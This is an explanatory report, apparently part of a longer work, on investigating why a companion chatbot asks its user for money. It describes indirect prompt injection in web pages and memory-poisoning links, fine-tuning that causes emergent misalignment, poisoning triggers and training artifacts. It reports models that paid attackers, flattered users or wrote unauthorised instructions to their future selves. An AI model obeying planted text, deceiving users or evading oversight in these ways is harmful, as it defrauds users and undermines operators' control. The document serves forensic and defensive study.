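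Ye and colleagues also suggest, without testing it, that an enthusiastic product page might make the model itself more enthusiastic, and so more likely to recommend a purchase, even if the page contains no instruction. If this happens, outside text can cause something very like persona drift, and an investigator could not detect the cause by searching the page for a command.

### When the model pays

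An agent with a payment tool can carry out the planted request itself, and its user may see nothing until the charge appears. Unit 42 describes four attempts to trigger such payments, in which web pages contained instructions to subscribe to a software plan, make a donation, buy running shoes, or send $5,000 to a PayPal account.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, by the security company Zscaler, examines and tests a similar scam. The scammers built a site that posed as documentation for a programming library. Hidden text on the site presented a $3 licence as the way to fix an error. To an agent working on that error, the payment would look like one more step in the job its user had given it. Zscaler built an agent with a web browser and a payment tool and ran it on 26 models. The agent made the payment when running on four of them: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash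 and two of Meta's Llama models.

The test involved no real money and the agent had no spending limit, so the result comes from a setup that gave the agent an unusual amount of trust. Zscaler also found that the cryptocurrency wallet named on the site had received payments, but these were larger than the site was asking for, and Zscaler suggests they may have come from earlier attacks. Human visitors could also see the site's payment options, so even a payment of the right amount would not prove that an AI agent had sent it.

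### When the model asks the user

A companion app without a payment tool can get money for an attacker only through its user. In the clearest precedent, described in *Not What You've Signed Up For* (2023), Abdelnabi, Greshake and colleagues hid instructions in a web page and opened it next to Bing Chat, a Microsoft chatbot that could read the page in the user's browser. The instructions were to talk like a pirate and secretly learn the user's name. The chatbot made conversation in character, led up to asking for the name, and tried to get the user to open a link that would send it to the attacker. The user did not have to ask about the page.

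The chatbot's odd character depended on the open page, not on the earlier conversation, and its questions served an outsider. Someone who read only the messages could mistake this for persona drift, because they would see a chatbot that had changed character and started asking about its user. The pirate accent made the demonstration easy to follow, but a real attacker would probably leave it out or have a companion chatbot keep the voice its user already knew.

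The request can also be simple. Khodayari and colleagues found 1,262 copies of an instruction to send the user to a different website, all on a single host. *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, Sewani's April 2026 report from the security company Forcepoint, describes a site with such an instruction, quite possibly the same one. The text was one pixel high and nearly transparent.

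Sometimes planted text is only meant to make the model vouch for something. Zscaler found a site that impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and contained hidden text presenting it as the official address. None of the 26 models accepted the fake site when they also had the real one. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when reading it alongside other web sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when reading it alone. A user would then get an ordinary recommendation, with no change in the assistant's character to notice.

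In the summarising trials, commercial models pointed out the planted text in their replies 25% of the time, and small open models did so about 5% of the time. In six cases, a model identified the instruction as malicious and followed it anyway, so a warning in the log does not mean the injection failed.

### When the instruction goes into memory

A chatbot that keeps a memory can save the planted instruction and act on it in a later session, when no outside page is open. Over 60 days, Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, meant to write something into an assistant's memory. Many of the links were behind buttons offering to summarise an article. Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a request already in the input box to summarise the article and remember the company as a trusted source. One prompt named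 a financial blog as the place to go for cryptocurrency advice.

All the prompts were promotional. They would make a chatbot more likely to recommend a product, which is different from asking for 200 dollars. Microsoft reports that their success varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. The 50 prompts are therefore only known attempts, and the number of memories they changed is unknown.

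This method complicates an investigation because the planted words arrive as the user's message. A conversation log may well record them as something the user typed, even if the user remembers only clicking a button, and the case would then look like user steering.

Hidden text on an ordinary page could reach the memory too. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* (August 2026) reports on a Forcepoint analysis in which an agent stores such text as a fact and relies on it weeks later in an unrelated task. The analysis is a threat model, which describes how an attack could work, not a report of an incident. A persona file like OpenClaw's is vulnerable to the same attack. The text saved in the memory or persona file may be the model's own paraphrase, with no link or account number to show that it came from outside.

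A suspicious note in memory does not prove that an outsider was involved. *OpenAI's models wrote instructions to their future selves* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in September that some of its models had written unauthorised instructions into the summaries that carry a long task past the context limit. The company found 27 such summaries in one training run of an unreleased model, and at least one of the instructions changed the model's later behaviour. These cases arose in training, not in a product, but an investigator who finds an instruction in a summary or memory still has to look for the page, email or message it came from before blaming a third party.

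### What scans of the web can establish

In April 2026 Google reported that it had searched Common Crawl, a public archive that takes monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion web pages, for phrases typical of prompt injection. It used its Gemini model to judge whether each passage fitted the document around it, and staff checked the results by hand. Most of the early matches were articles about prompt injection. Among the genuine injections, malicious ones rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no count, so the increase could be a handful of pages or thousands. Most of what it found looked like pranks or experiments by individual site owners. The archive leaves out most social media, where a companion app's users may be more likely to come across planted text.

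Requests for money are a small part of what the scans found. Khodayari and colleagues sorted their 15,387 instructions by purpose, with no category for payments. The most common wording, with 3,504 copies, was a request for random numbers. In Unit 42's data, the most common aim was irrelevant output, at 28.6%. Two of the ten examples in Sewani's report are attempts to get money, one through a donation link and the other through the $5,000 PayPal request.

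The reports also overlap, so adding up the three companies' cases would count some sites twice. Unit 42 had already described the site with the PayPal request, and the running-shoe site appears in both Unit 42's list and Zscaler's. Sewani takes the exact sum and step-by-step directions in the PayPal text as signs that its writer meant it for immediate use, but a joker could have written the same thing. Sewani also takes wording that recurs across sites as a sign of organised tooling, but site owners copying one another would produce the same pattern. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, which compares the Google and Forcepoint reports, notes that neither team found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

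Finding planted text on a page does not show that any chatbot obeyed it. Unit 42 describes a scam advertisement with 24 attempts to make an AI reviewer approve it, but knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack worked on a deployed ad checker. Models followed the planted instruction in 81 of 5,200 trials (1.6%) by Khodayari and colleagues. Small models reading plain text did so in 8% of trials, and commercial models did so in 0.6% across all formats.

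These rates are lower than the 95% that Edelman and colleagues recorded, but the studies measured different things. Khodayari and colleagues used text that people had put on websites, most of it crude and widely copied. Edelman and colleagues wrote their own text, which imitated the user and asked for harmless tasks. So most planted text now on the web probably fails against a good model, but a careful attacker could do much better.

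Whether planted text explains a particular complaint depends on whether it matches the request. A demand for random numbers on the page that Mara opened at turn 52 would not explain the request for 200 dollars. But if the page contained the same bank account number that she gave her user, the low average rate at which chatbots obey planted text would hardly matter, because two independent sources are very unlikely to produce the same long number.

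### The traces and how long they last

The best evidence of an injection is the copy of the page that entered the context, because it contains what the model received. Methods for tracing a reply to the text that caused it start from this copy. If the product didn't keep it, the investigator has to use the live page, which may have changed since.

Planted text can stay up for a long time. Khodayari and colleagues checked Internet Archive copies of pages that contained planted text in October 2025, and 66% of the copies from a year earlier already had planted text. That figure leaves out pages whose planted text had been removed before October 2025. Their later check is a better guide to what an investigator will find. Of 4,608 instructions in the body of a page, 1,583 (34%) had gone by January 2026, for example because a job advertisement had expired or a form had changed.

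An archived copy can sometimes replace the lost one. For 89% to 95% of the researchers' pages, the Internet Archive had a version from within a week of the date they wanted. But these were public pages that crawlers could reach. An email or a page behind a login is unlikely to have an archived copy. A malicious site can also show the planted text only to AI agents, so that the archive and the investigator's browser both receive a clean page. Unit 42 found text that a script assembled only after the page loaded, so even a saved copy of the page's code may not contain the text in readable form.

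An entry in memory can remain after the page that produced it is gone. Microsoft advises users to delete entries they don't recognise, which is sensible protection but destroys evidence unless they first copy the entry and its date. The date can then be compared with the user's browsing history and the links they clicked, though these records may not last as long as the memory. The searches that Microsoft suggests to companies using its security software go back at most 30 days, so they would miss an instruction saved six weeks before the chatbot acted on it. A persona file may carry the date of its last change, but any later edit, even a harmless one by the chatbot itself, replaces that date.

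In Mara's case, finding no injected text on the page today would not rule out an injection at turn 52. The investigator would need the copy of the page that the app fetched that evening and the contents of her memory before the session began.

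## How training and the operator's instructions produce a request

Suppose an investigator recovers the page that Mara opened at turn 52 and the contents of her memory, and finds nothing planted in either. The request for 200 dollars may then come from the training that set the model's weights or from the instructions the operator put at the top of the context, both of which were in place before the conversation began. The user normally sees neither. To find them, the investigator has to compare many conversations or get records from the companies involved.

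### Narrow training that changes the whole character

Developers often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a small set of examples to fit it to a task. The operator of a companion app might fine-tune one on romantic dialogue. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that such training can alter a model's general character, an effect called emergent misalignment. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), the effect did not appear when the code was secure, or when the requests asked for flawed code for educational purposes. The apparent intent behind the code therefore seemed to matter as well as the flaws.

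Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the result at OpenAI and found that bad advice has the same effect as bad code. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Training on wrong answers in any of the fields made the model broadly harmful, while training on correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, one version trained only on incorrect car advice suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

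To see what had changed inside the model, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into components, many of which correspond to recognisable ideas. Among 2.1 million components, they looked for those that had become more active after the training and changed the model's behaviour when adjusted. The strongest one responds to speech by morally dubious characters, so they named it the "toxic persona". Turning it up made the original GPT-4o give harmful answers, and turning it down made the fine-tuned models behave better. This fits Marks and colleagues' explanation that bad answers strengthen the character who would give them.

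A training set can cause misalignment even if only part of it is bad. With the total held at 6,000 examples, the model became misaligned when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The toxic persona component was already more active at 5% bad data, when the test questions still detected no misalignment. Training the misaligned model on about 120 examples of secure code brought the rate of misaligned answers down to 0.1%. A developer could therefore introduce such a fault in one version and remove it in the next, so an investigator needs to test the version that was running on the day of the complaint.

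Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured how much the effect varies. They fine-tuned eight models with public weights on 13 datasets and tested them for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), on subjects outside the training data. They scored each change as

Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

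A model that deceived in 60% of replies before the training and 80% afterwards would score 0.5, because it had moved half the remaining distance to 100%. Average scores across all behaviours and datasets ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, with no clear relation to model size. Qwen's near-zero score may reflect the fine-tuning method, which left parts of its unusual architecture unchanged.

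Deception rose in every model, though only by 0.005 in Qwen3.8-27B. Gemma 4 31B hardly changed overall (0.079) but scored 0.425 on deception. The eight questions that most researchers use to detect emergent misalignment can miss such a change. Fine-tuning on faulty mathematics left the models' average score on those questions at zero but raised deception by 0.31.

None of these experiments tested whether a model asks its user for money or secrecy. Wang and colleagues tested whether a model would recommend fraud, which is different from defrauding its user. The results make training a plausible cause of such requests, but they don't show how often it causes them.

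### Behaviour that appears only with a cue

Good training examples can hide a fault without removing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes. Of these, 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. None of the model's answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% were when the user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip.

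In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code and then on as many as 10,000 examples of good conversation. The models could pass the standard questions and still misbehave when a prompt contained cues related to code. Wang and colleagues found that about 120 good examples repair a model, but they did not test the repaired model with such cues, so it might still misbehave when given them. Dubiński and colleagues also retested the control in which users asked for flawed code for educational purposes. GPT-4.1 trained on this data gave misaligned answers when the questions resembled the training prompts, so the educational framing had not prevented misalignment as fully as it had seemed to.

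In a companion app the cue could be a subject such as an unhappy marriage. Users who talked about work would never see the behaviour, and neither would an investigator who opened a fresh session with small talk. Before ruling out training, the investigator should try fresh sessions that cover the same subjects in a similar style.

An attacker can create a cue deliberately by planting documents in the training data, which is known as data poisoning. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text, each containing ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the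 trigger and wrote normally without it. Those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests only when trigger words followed them. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data. In a related test, a trigger made a model switch from English to German. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the trigger's effect, so later updates may partly erase a planted behaviour.

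Souly and colleagues did not train a model to ask for money. A thief who did so would need to choose a trigger phrase carefully, because few users would type a rare one, and a common one would give the developer more chances to notice the behaviour in testing. The thief could avoid both problems by putting a rare trigger on web pages that the chatbot might open. An investigator who saved such a page would find an odd phrase but no instruction, and might well dismiss it.

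Poisoning stores the details of a request in the model's weights, whereas an injected request for payment normally brings the account number into the context. If a reply contains a working account number that appears nowhere in the full context, the number probably came from the weights, through poisoning or ordinary memorisation.

### Tracing a trait to training data

A developer who suspects training still has to find the examples responsible, and persona vectors are one way to look for them. A persona vector is built like the Assistant Axis, but for a single trait, such as sycophancy:

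persona vector = (mean activation in replies that show the trait) − (mean activation in replies that do not)

According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), software can extract such a vector from only a plain-language description of the trait, and developers can use it to monitor a model or screen its training data. To screen the data, they run each example through the model and measure how far the resulting activations point along the vector. They can then remove the highest-scoring examples and train again.

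The method works well in some cases. *Concept Influence* (2026) compares several filters on small models fine-tuned on data that causes emergent misalignment. Filters based on trait vectors reduced sycophancy more than influence functions, an older and slower technique that estimates how much each training example contributed to a given output. One of the best filters scored the difference between the reply in the training data and the reply the model would have given anyway. This probably helps because it picks out examples that would increase a trait rather than those that only match what the model already does.

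*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that a similar filter failed. In earlier work, removing the 30,000 highest-scoring examples had eliminated 63% of a different unwanted behaviour, but removing 60,000 had no effect on sycophancy. The researchers conclude that the trait was spread thinly across the data rather than concentrated in a small set of bad examples. If a tendency to plead for gifts had a similar origin, a developer could show that training caused it but be unable to identify a document responsible.

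The relevant data may also come from an earlier stage of training than the developer expects. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) took vectors from early checkpoints of the OLMo 3 7B model, when it had only begun learning to predict text, and found that they still changed the finished assistant's behaviour. It concludes that later training mostly turns existing traits up or down. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) therefore applies a sycophancy vector to the data from every stage to compare the stages.

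The vectors can be hard to get. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) describes a trait for which the standard procedure produced no usable vector, though a vector from a related fine-tuned model worked. All these methods require the model's weights, as do measurements along the Assistant Axis, and screening also requires the model's training data.

### Two changes that OpenAI traced to training

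An outsider can look for two signs that the behaviour is a training artifact: it recurs across unrelated users and new sessions, and it begins with a particular model version.

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 fits this description closely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the dates. The company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it was clear that the model was flattering users, validating their doubts and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to limit the effects, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

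Like other developers, OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes combined to weaken its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. There is strong evidence that the update as a whole caused the sycophancy, because the behaviour arrived with it and the company removed it by going back to the old version. The evidence that the ratings contributed is weaker, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not describe an experiment that tested each change separately.

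The company's checks before the release had not stopped it. The results of its automated tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy specifically. A request for money that came from training could get through the same way if nobody had tested for it.

The new system prompt on Sunday night partly covered up a fault in the weights, so an outsider who saw the flattery decrease might have wrongly concluded that the old prompt had caused it. OpenAI also had not announced the update in advance, because it expected the effect to be subtle, so users had no obvious date to compare with their own experience.

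OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a training artifact that looked even more like the product of a prompt. After GPT-5.1 was released, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%. The company later found that 66.7% of the mentions were in replies to users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality, although those replies made up only 2.5% of the total. Mentions of goblins were therefore about 78 times as common in Nerdy replies as in the rest. The personality's system prompt called for playful language, but the portions OpenAI published do not mention goblins.

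OpenAI compared pairs of outputs from training, with and without the creatures, and found that the reward signal for the Nerdy personality tended to favour the outputs with creatures in 76.2% of the datasets it examined. During training, the habit grew at nearly the same relative rate without the Nerdy prompt as with it. OpenAI thinks the habit then spread further because the company reused some of the model's own replies as training examples. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins even more often than the version before it.

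A habit of asking for presents could spread in the same way, from a romantic personality to the default assistant. At first nearly all the complaints would come from users of the romantic personality, so an investigator would suspect its system prompt. The habit might also grow over several versions, with no clear starting date.

OpenAI could see these patterns because it had records of what its models wrote for all their users. Someone outside the company would have to generate the conversations themselves. If a behaviour appears in one fresh session out of a thousand, they would need about 3,000 sessions for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

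### Instructions from the operator and from other users

An operator can produce a request most directly by writing it into the system prompt, and Lin and colleagues' review of 88 commercial products shows that instructions against users' interests are common. But the prompt doesn't have to mention money. If it tells a character to be needy and to bring up the app's gift shop, the model can combine the two instructions into a request for a gift. An investigator who searches the prompt only for the words of the request may miss the instructions that led to it.

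On many companion apps, a stranger has written part of the chatbot's instructions. Brigham, Qin and Kohno (2026), in *Examining Risks in the AI Companion Application Ecosystem*, found 489 such apps in Apple's and Google's app stores and examined 30 in December 2025. The sample was the ten with the most reviews, ten more from the top tenth and ten from the rest. On 16 of the 30, users could create characters and share them publicly, and 13 of those let the creator describe the character in free text. Nine had leaderboards of characters or creators, and three had creator programmes with perks such as exchangeable rewards. These features give creators a reason to write characters that hold people's attention.

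A request may come directly from a stranger's description of the character, as with the possessive companion in Chen and Hiniker's study. If the stranger also added their own payment link, the case would be closer to third-party injection, even though the text was where the operator's instructions usually go. When the description is the source, changing the platform's own system prompt might do little, whereas removing the character would protect everyone else who talks to it.

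### What companion apps sell, and in whose voice

Brigham and colleagues also recorded how the 30 apps make money. Nineteen sold some form of enhanced chat, such as unlimited messages, through a subscription or an in-app currency. Seven let users dress the companion, mostly or entirely for payment. Six gave users in-app currency for watching advertisements, and three for spending time in the app. PolyBuzz offered a large discount on its currency to users who linked a credit card.

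Some of the selling and pleading came in the companion's voice. EVA AI Girlfriend presented advertisements for its premium subscription as if the companion had written them. When the researcher tried to leave a chat, two apps displayed a plea from the companion suggesting that it would be cruel to go. Replika's account deletion screen showed the companion with crossed arms and the words "Is this the end?"

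A message in the companion's voice may be fixed text that a designer wrote to appear whenever a user taps a certain button, rather than output from the language model. Brigham and colleagues studied only what appeared on the screen, so they could not tell which messages the model had composed. An investigator with the operator's records can check whether a sentence is among the model's outputs. Without those records, the investigator can look for identical wording on several unrelated accounts, which suggests fixed text, though a model can also repeat stock phrases. If the text is fixed, rerunning the model will not explain it.

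An app's reward system can also make an operator's design look like persona drift. Twelve of the apps had levels, some of which measured "intimacy" and rose as the user interacted with the companion. Reaching a new level could unlock features such as asking for photos. If an app starts to offer gifts at a certain level, the offer will come after the user and companion have gradually grown closer, as it would with drift. But other users who reach the same level should receive a similar offer, whatever they have been talking about.

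Brigham and colleagues call these designs potential dark patterns, meaning interface designs that push people towards choices that benefit the company. They do not settle how much the designs affect users. They sent each app only nine scripted messages and bought nothing, so their results do not show what happens to a subscriber 60 turns into a conversation. They caution that their counts do not represent all companion apps.

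### Bots built to take money

A chatbot built to defraud people is doing what its operator intends when it asks for money. The operator writes a system prompt to obtain the money and chooses a model that will comply, so restoring the default persona or filtering web pages is irrelevant. The useful steps are to report the account to the platform that carries the messages and to the payment company.

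A scam bot's first contact can be a friendly message on social media, so the victim may not know a chatbot is involved. It helps to ask who started the conversation. Mara's user installed an app and chose to talk to her, which makes an ordinary scam bot less likely, although a fraudster could publish an app too.

White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*, used conversations between a simulated victim and suspected scammers on Bluesky, Truth Social and WhatsApp. Across 942 pairs of these conversations, they found 3,513 scammer messages that appeared word for word in both conversations of a pair. Such repetition suggests a script but does not prove that a machine was writing, since a person can paste from a script too.

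A scam bot and an honest chatbot influenced by an attacker can send the same request with the same account number, so an investigator needs to see the system prompt or find out who owns the account to tell them apart.

### Identifying a hidden configuration from outside

Investigators rarely get to read a scammer's system prompt, but they can often talk to the bot. White and colleagues tested how much ordinary conversation can reveal. They had a small language model, which they call a detective, chat with bots on 70 everyday subjects such as refunds and insurance. The chats produced 240,000 transcripts from six underlying language models and 40 system prompts.

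Their first method identifies the base model. It counts words and short character sequences, measures features of style such as punctuation and sentence length, and compares the results with examples from each of six models. It was right 98% of the time overall, and 95% of the time for two models from the same family, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. This could help with a suspected training artifact, because it can show whether two products that behave in the same odd way run on the same model. But the method can choose only among the six models, so it would misidentify a bot running on a seventh as one of them.

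The same approach can pick out a system prompt from a list of candidates. With two candidates, it was right 91.4% of the time on average, but with many, its accuracy was about 63% at best. Accuracy also depends on how much the prompts differ. The approach distinguished a prompt from a short summary of it nearly 99% of the time, but from a paraphrase less than 80% of the time. It needs about 1,000 sample conversations for each combination of model and prompt, which nobody will have for a scammer's private instructions.

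White and colleagues therefore built a second method, called fingerprinting. It processes two conversations together and scores how likely they are to come from the same agent, meaning the same base model with the same system prompt. They trained it on 15 system prompts and tested it on five others not used in training. The agents in each test pair shared a base model, so only their system prompts could differ.

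They report the results as AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct matches against false ones. It has a simple interpretation:

AUC = the probability that a random same-agent pair scores higher than a random different-agent pair

A method that guesses has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1.

| Conversations compared | What "same" means | AUC from a single comparison | AUC from 50 combined |
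|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated bots with unseen prompts | Same base model and system prompt | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Customer service bots of five airlines | Same airline's bot | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Suspected scammers | Same account | 0.81 | Not reported |

For the airlines, the researchers removed company names, destinations and flight details so that the method could not simply recognise the airline. For the scammers, removing repeated messages lowered the AUC from 0.96 to 0.81. The paper's introduction gives 0.87, but the detailed results support 0.81.

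An AUC of 0.77 still allows many errors. At one setting, the method recognised 36.7% of same-agent pairs and wrongly matched 9.5% of different-agent pairs. If an investigator used this setting to compare one scam conversation with 1,000 others, ten of them from the same agent, the method would find about four of the ten and wrongly flag about 94 of the rest. With 50 conversations per agent, it recognised 76.1% of same-agent pairs and wrongly matched 7.3% of different-agent pairs. An auditor of a public chatbot can collect 50 conversations, but a scam victim usually has only one.

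Rewriting every reply with another model lowered the AUC by about 0.10, so disguise makes matching harder but doesn't prevent it. In 24-turn conversations, the AUC also fell from 0.88 for the first three turns to 0.77 for stretches that went past the sixth. A request at turn 60 comes where the method is probably weakest, so an investigator should also compare the openings of the conversations.

Correctly matching two chatbots to the same system prompt does not show that the same criminal group runs both, because people can copy and sell prompts. One group can also use many prompts. For the scammers, the researchers knew only that two conversations came from the same account, not whether they used the same prompt or any prompt. A match between two characters on the same companion app would mean little, because the app may add the same standing instructions to both.

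If Mara's conversation matches 50 new ones from the same app, her configuration was probably the usual one that evening, but the match also doesn't show what the prompt contains. The configuration might include an order to ask for money, or it might be a harmless prompt on a model that sometimes drifts. If the conversations do not match, the operator may have changed the prompt or the model since then, but planted text or an hour of intimate talk could also have changed how she wrote.

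## What records survive and what they miss

Comparing conversations can suggest that Mara was running on an unusual configuration when she asked for 200 dollars, but only records can show what that configuration contained. Her user has some of these records on his phone. The company behind the app has most of the others, and a few are with outsiders, such as the owner of the web page she opened at turn 52.

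| Record | Who usually has it | What it helps to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Messages with their times | User's phone, operator | Whether the user or the character introduced the idea (steering or drift) |
| Memory entries and the character's description | Operator, sometimes the phone | Whether an earlier session stored planted text, or a character's creator wrote the behaviour in |
| System prompt, with past versions | Operator | Whether the operator asked for it |
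| Page or email as the model received it | Operator, sometimes the user's own computer | Whether an outsider planted it |
| Model version and dates of updates | Model's developer, sometimes the log | Whether it began with a change in training |
| Payment details | Bank, app store, payment company | Who would have gained |
| Similar requests in other accounts | Operator | Whether a prompt, a model or a shared web page is behind it |

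### What a companion app leaves on the phone

Comeaux, Spinosa and colleagues (2026), in *Ex Machina*, looked for records of this kind in six companion apps: Replika, Kindroid, Character.AI, Linky.AI, Persona.AI and Fantasy.AI. They ran the apps on an Android emulator, a program that imitates a phone, and rooted it to reach files that Android normally keeps private to each app. They also intercepted the traffic between the apps and their servers. After chatting with the characters, they copied and searched the emulated phone's storage.

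Four of the apps kept conversations on the phone in unencrypted databases. Kindroid and Character.AI kept them on servers, but left on the phone login tokens, which are strings of characters that show a server the user has signed in. With these tokens, the researchers could request the full history just as the app does. An investigator who does the same takes data from a company's servers, which may need legal authority beyond what is needed to search the phone.

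Besides messages, the phone stored data about the user and the character. Replika's database had a table of facts about the user and, for some conversations, the character's internal thoughts. Kindroid's encrypted files contained the character's backstory, its memory of the user and directives about how it should communicate. Comeaux and colleagues could decrypt them because the app had used the user's ID as the password. If Mara ran on an app built like Kindroid, her user's phone might contain the lines that made her needy, and he would not have to wait for the operator to produce them.

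Linky.AI, Persona.AI and Fantasy.AI also let users message one another, and store those messages in a separate database. It is worth checking which database a plea for money came from, because a person may have sent it. Linky.AI also keeps separate files for characters whose messages the user never answered. If one of those files contains a request, nothing the user wrote in that conversation can have steered it.

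Persona.AI and Fantasy.AI were almost the same product under two names, with the same characters, database design and identifier for AI processing. Complaints from users of both would therefore more likely reflect one operator's configuration than a training artifact, even though they would look like evidence from two independent products.

The items the researchers list include no complete system prompt and no copy of a web page, so a phone search would be unlikely to settle whether Mara read planted text at turn 52. The researchers did not examine iPhones and had no access to data on the companies' servers.

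### What remains after deletion

People who feel ashamed of a conversation often delete it before they complain. Comeaux and colleagues tested what each app's own delete function removed.

| App | What the user could delete | What the researchers could still find |
|---|---|---|
| Replika | The account | Complete conversations, in log files meant for crash reports |
| Kindroid | The account | No conversations, on the phone or through the server |
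| Character.AI | Single messages, or the account | Nothing through the server; backups unknown |
| Linky.AI | A conversation | The original conversation, because the app had only started a new one |
| Persona.AI and Fantasy.AI | A conversation | The messages, in a file where the database notes changes before applying them |

All the apps that stored conversations on the phone left deleted messages behind, but the two that relied on servers left nothing the researchers could reach. Closing the Kindroid account would have destroyed the evidence.

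Of the six apps, only Character.AI let users delete single messages, which makes its histories easier to misread. If a user asks a character to play a kidnapped woman who needs a ransom and later deletes that request, the remaining messages would look like persona drift. A new copy from the server would have the same gap.

### What an agent leaves on a computer

An agent that runs on its owner's computer usually leaves many more records. To identify them, Gruber and Hilgert installed OpenClaw, the open-source personal assistant, on a virtual machine and copied the whole disk after each action they took. They then compared consecutive copies to see which files each action had created, changed, renamed or deleted. Investigators can use the resulting catalogue to examine a real computer without repeating the experiment.

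They sort the traces into five "planes": reasoning, identity and configuration, knowledge, communication, and actions. To test these categories, they applied them to the traces other researchers had published for ChatGPT's mobile app and for AutoGen, a framework for building agents, and every trace fit. The ChatGPT app had almost nothing under reasoning or actions. Like ChatGPT's, the traces that Comeaux and colleagues found in companion apps mostly cover identity, knowledge and communication.

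OpenClaw's session transcripts are the richest source. They contain the user's messages, the agent's replies, and every tool call with its input and output. If the agent opened a web page, the transcript may include the text the tool returned, a record that the companion apps lacked. When someone deletes a session, OpenClaw renames the transcript file instead of erasing it.

OpenClaw can start a helper agent for part of a job, and the helper's transcript labels the main agent's instructions as coming from the user. An investigator who took this label literally might blame the owner for steering the helper. Telegram messages carry the sender's name and ID, so an investigator can check whether the owner or somebody else wrote them. The transcript also includes text that the user never saw. With Gemini models, for instance, OpenClaw passed on only the part of a reply marked as final.

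Two other sets of files help with timing. OpenClaw keeps dated backups of its main configuration file, and the last backup before an incident gives a fair idea of the settings at the time, including the model and who was allowed to message the agent. The list of scheduled jobs and their run history can explain a message that arrives when nobody has written to the agent. But a user's request for a reminder sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes added a line to a file of periodic tasks instead, so both need checking.

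### Who changed the persona file

OpenClaw keeps its agent's personality and limits in a text file called SOUL.md. Suppose Mara has a similar file, and a paragraph about her debts was added to it at 21:14 last Tuesday. Whoever supplied that paragraph probably also gave Mara the reason for tonight's request.

The transcript records the operation and the text when the agent changes a file with its own editing tools, but it has no entry when a person opens the file in an ordinary editor. The investigator should therefore search the session that was running at 21:14 for edits to the file. The search should also cover any commands the agent ran on the computer, since those could have changed the file too.

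If the agent made the edit, the next step is to read back through the transcript. A few messages earlier, the owner may have asked for a character with money troubles, in which case the paragraph came from his request. If the agent had just opened a page or an email containing the story about the debts, an outsider probably wrote it. If the transcript contains neither, the model may have made up the debts itself, which makes drift or a training artifact more likely.

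If no transcript contains the edit, somebody changed the file directly. This will usually be the owner, but it could be someone else in the household or an intruder. The computer's login records may help tell them apart.

This test follows from what Gruber and Hilgert found about the files, though they did not try it on a real injection. It can also mislead an investigator. An owner might paste in a personality he copied from a malicious website, in which case he made the edit but an outsider wrote the text. A prepared link of the sort Microsoft found in emails could cause the same error. However, the transcripts preserve the agent's earlier edits and their times, even after a later change has replaced the file's own date.

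### What is usually missing

Even OpenClaw does not save the full context that the model received. It sometimes keeps a report of which files it added to the system prompt, but the report may disappear or describe only the latest state. The investigator has to rebuild the prompt from files that may have changed since. Users of a commercial companion app cannot rebuild it at all, because the operator assembles the prompt on its own servers.

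The model's name is easier to find than its exact version. OpenClaw records the model used in each session and any switch partway through, and the ChatGPT mobile app saves a version with each conversation. But a developer can change a model without changing its name. OpenAI's April 2025 update, which flattered users, kept the name GPT-4o, so a log with only that name would not show whether a reply came from the model before or after the update.

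Much of the model's reasoning is also unavailable. Some models return their private reasoning in full, but Gruber and Hilgert note that the providers of leading models such as Claude and Gemini return a summary and an encrypted version. They found the summaries from Gemini 2.5 Flash informative, but they also cite research showing that models often omit cues that shaped an answer from their reasoning. A summary that doesn't mention the page Mara opened is therefore weak evidence that the page had no effect.

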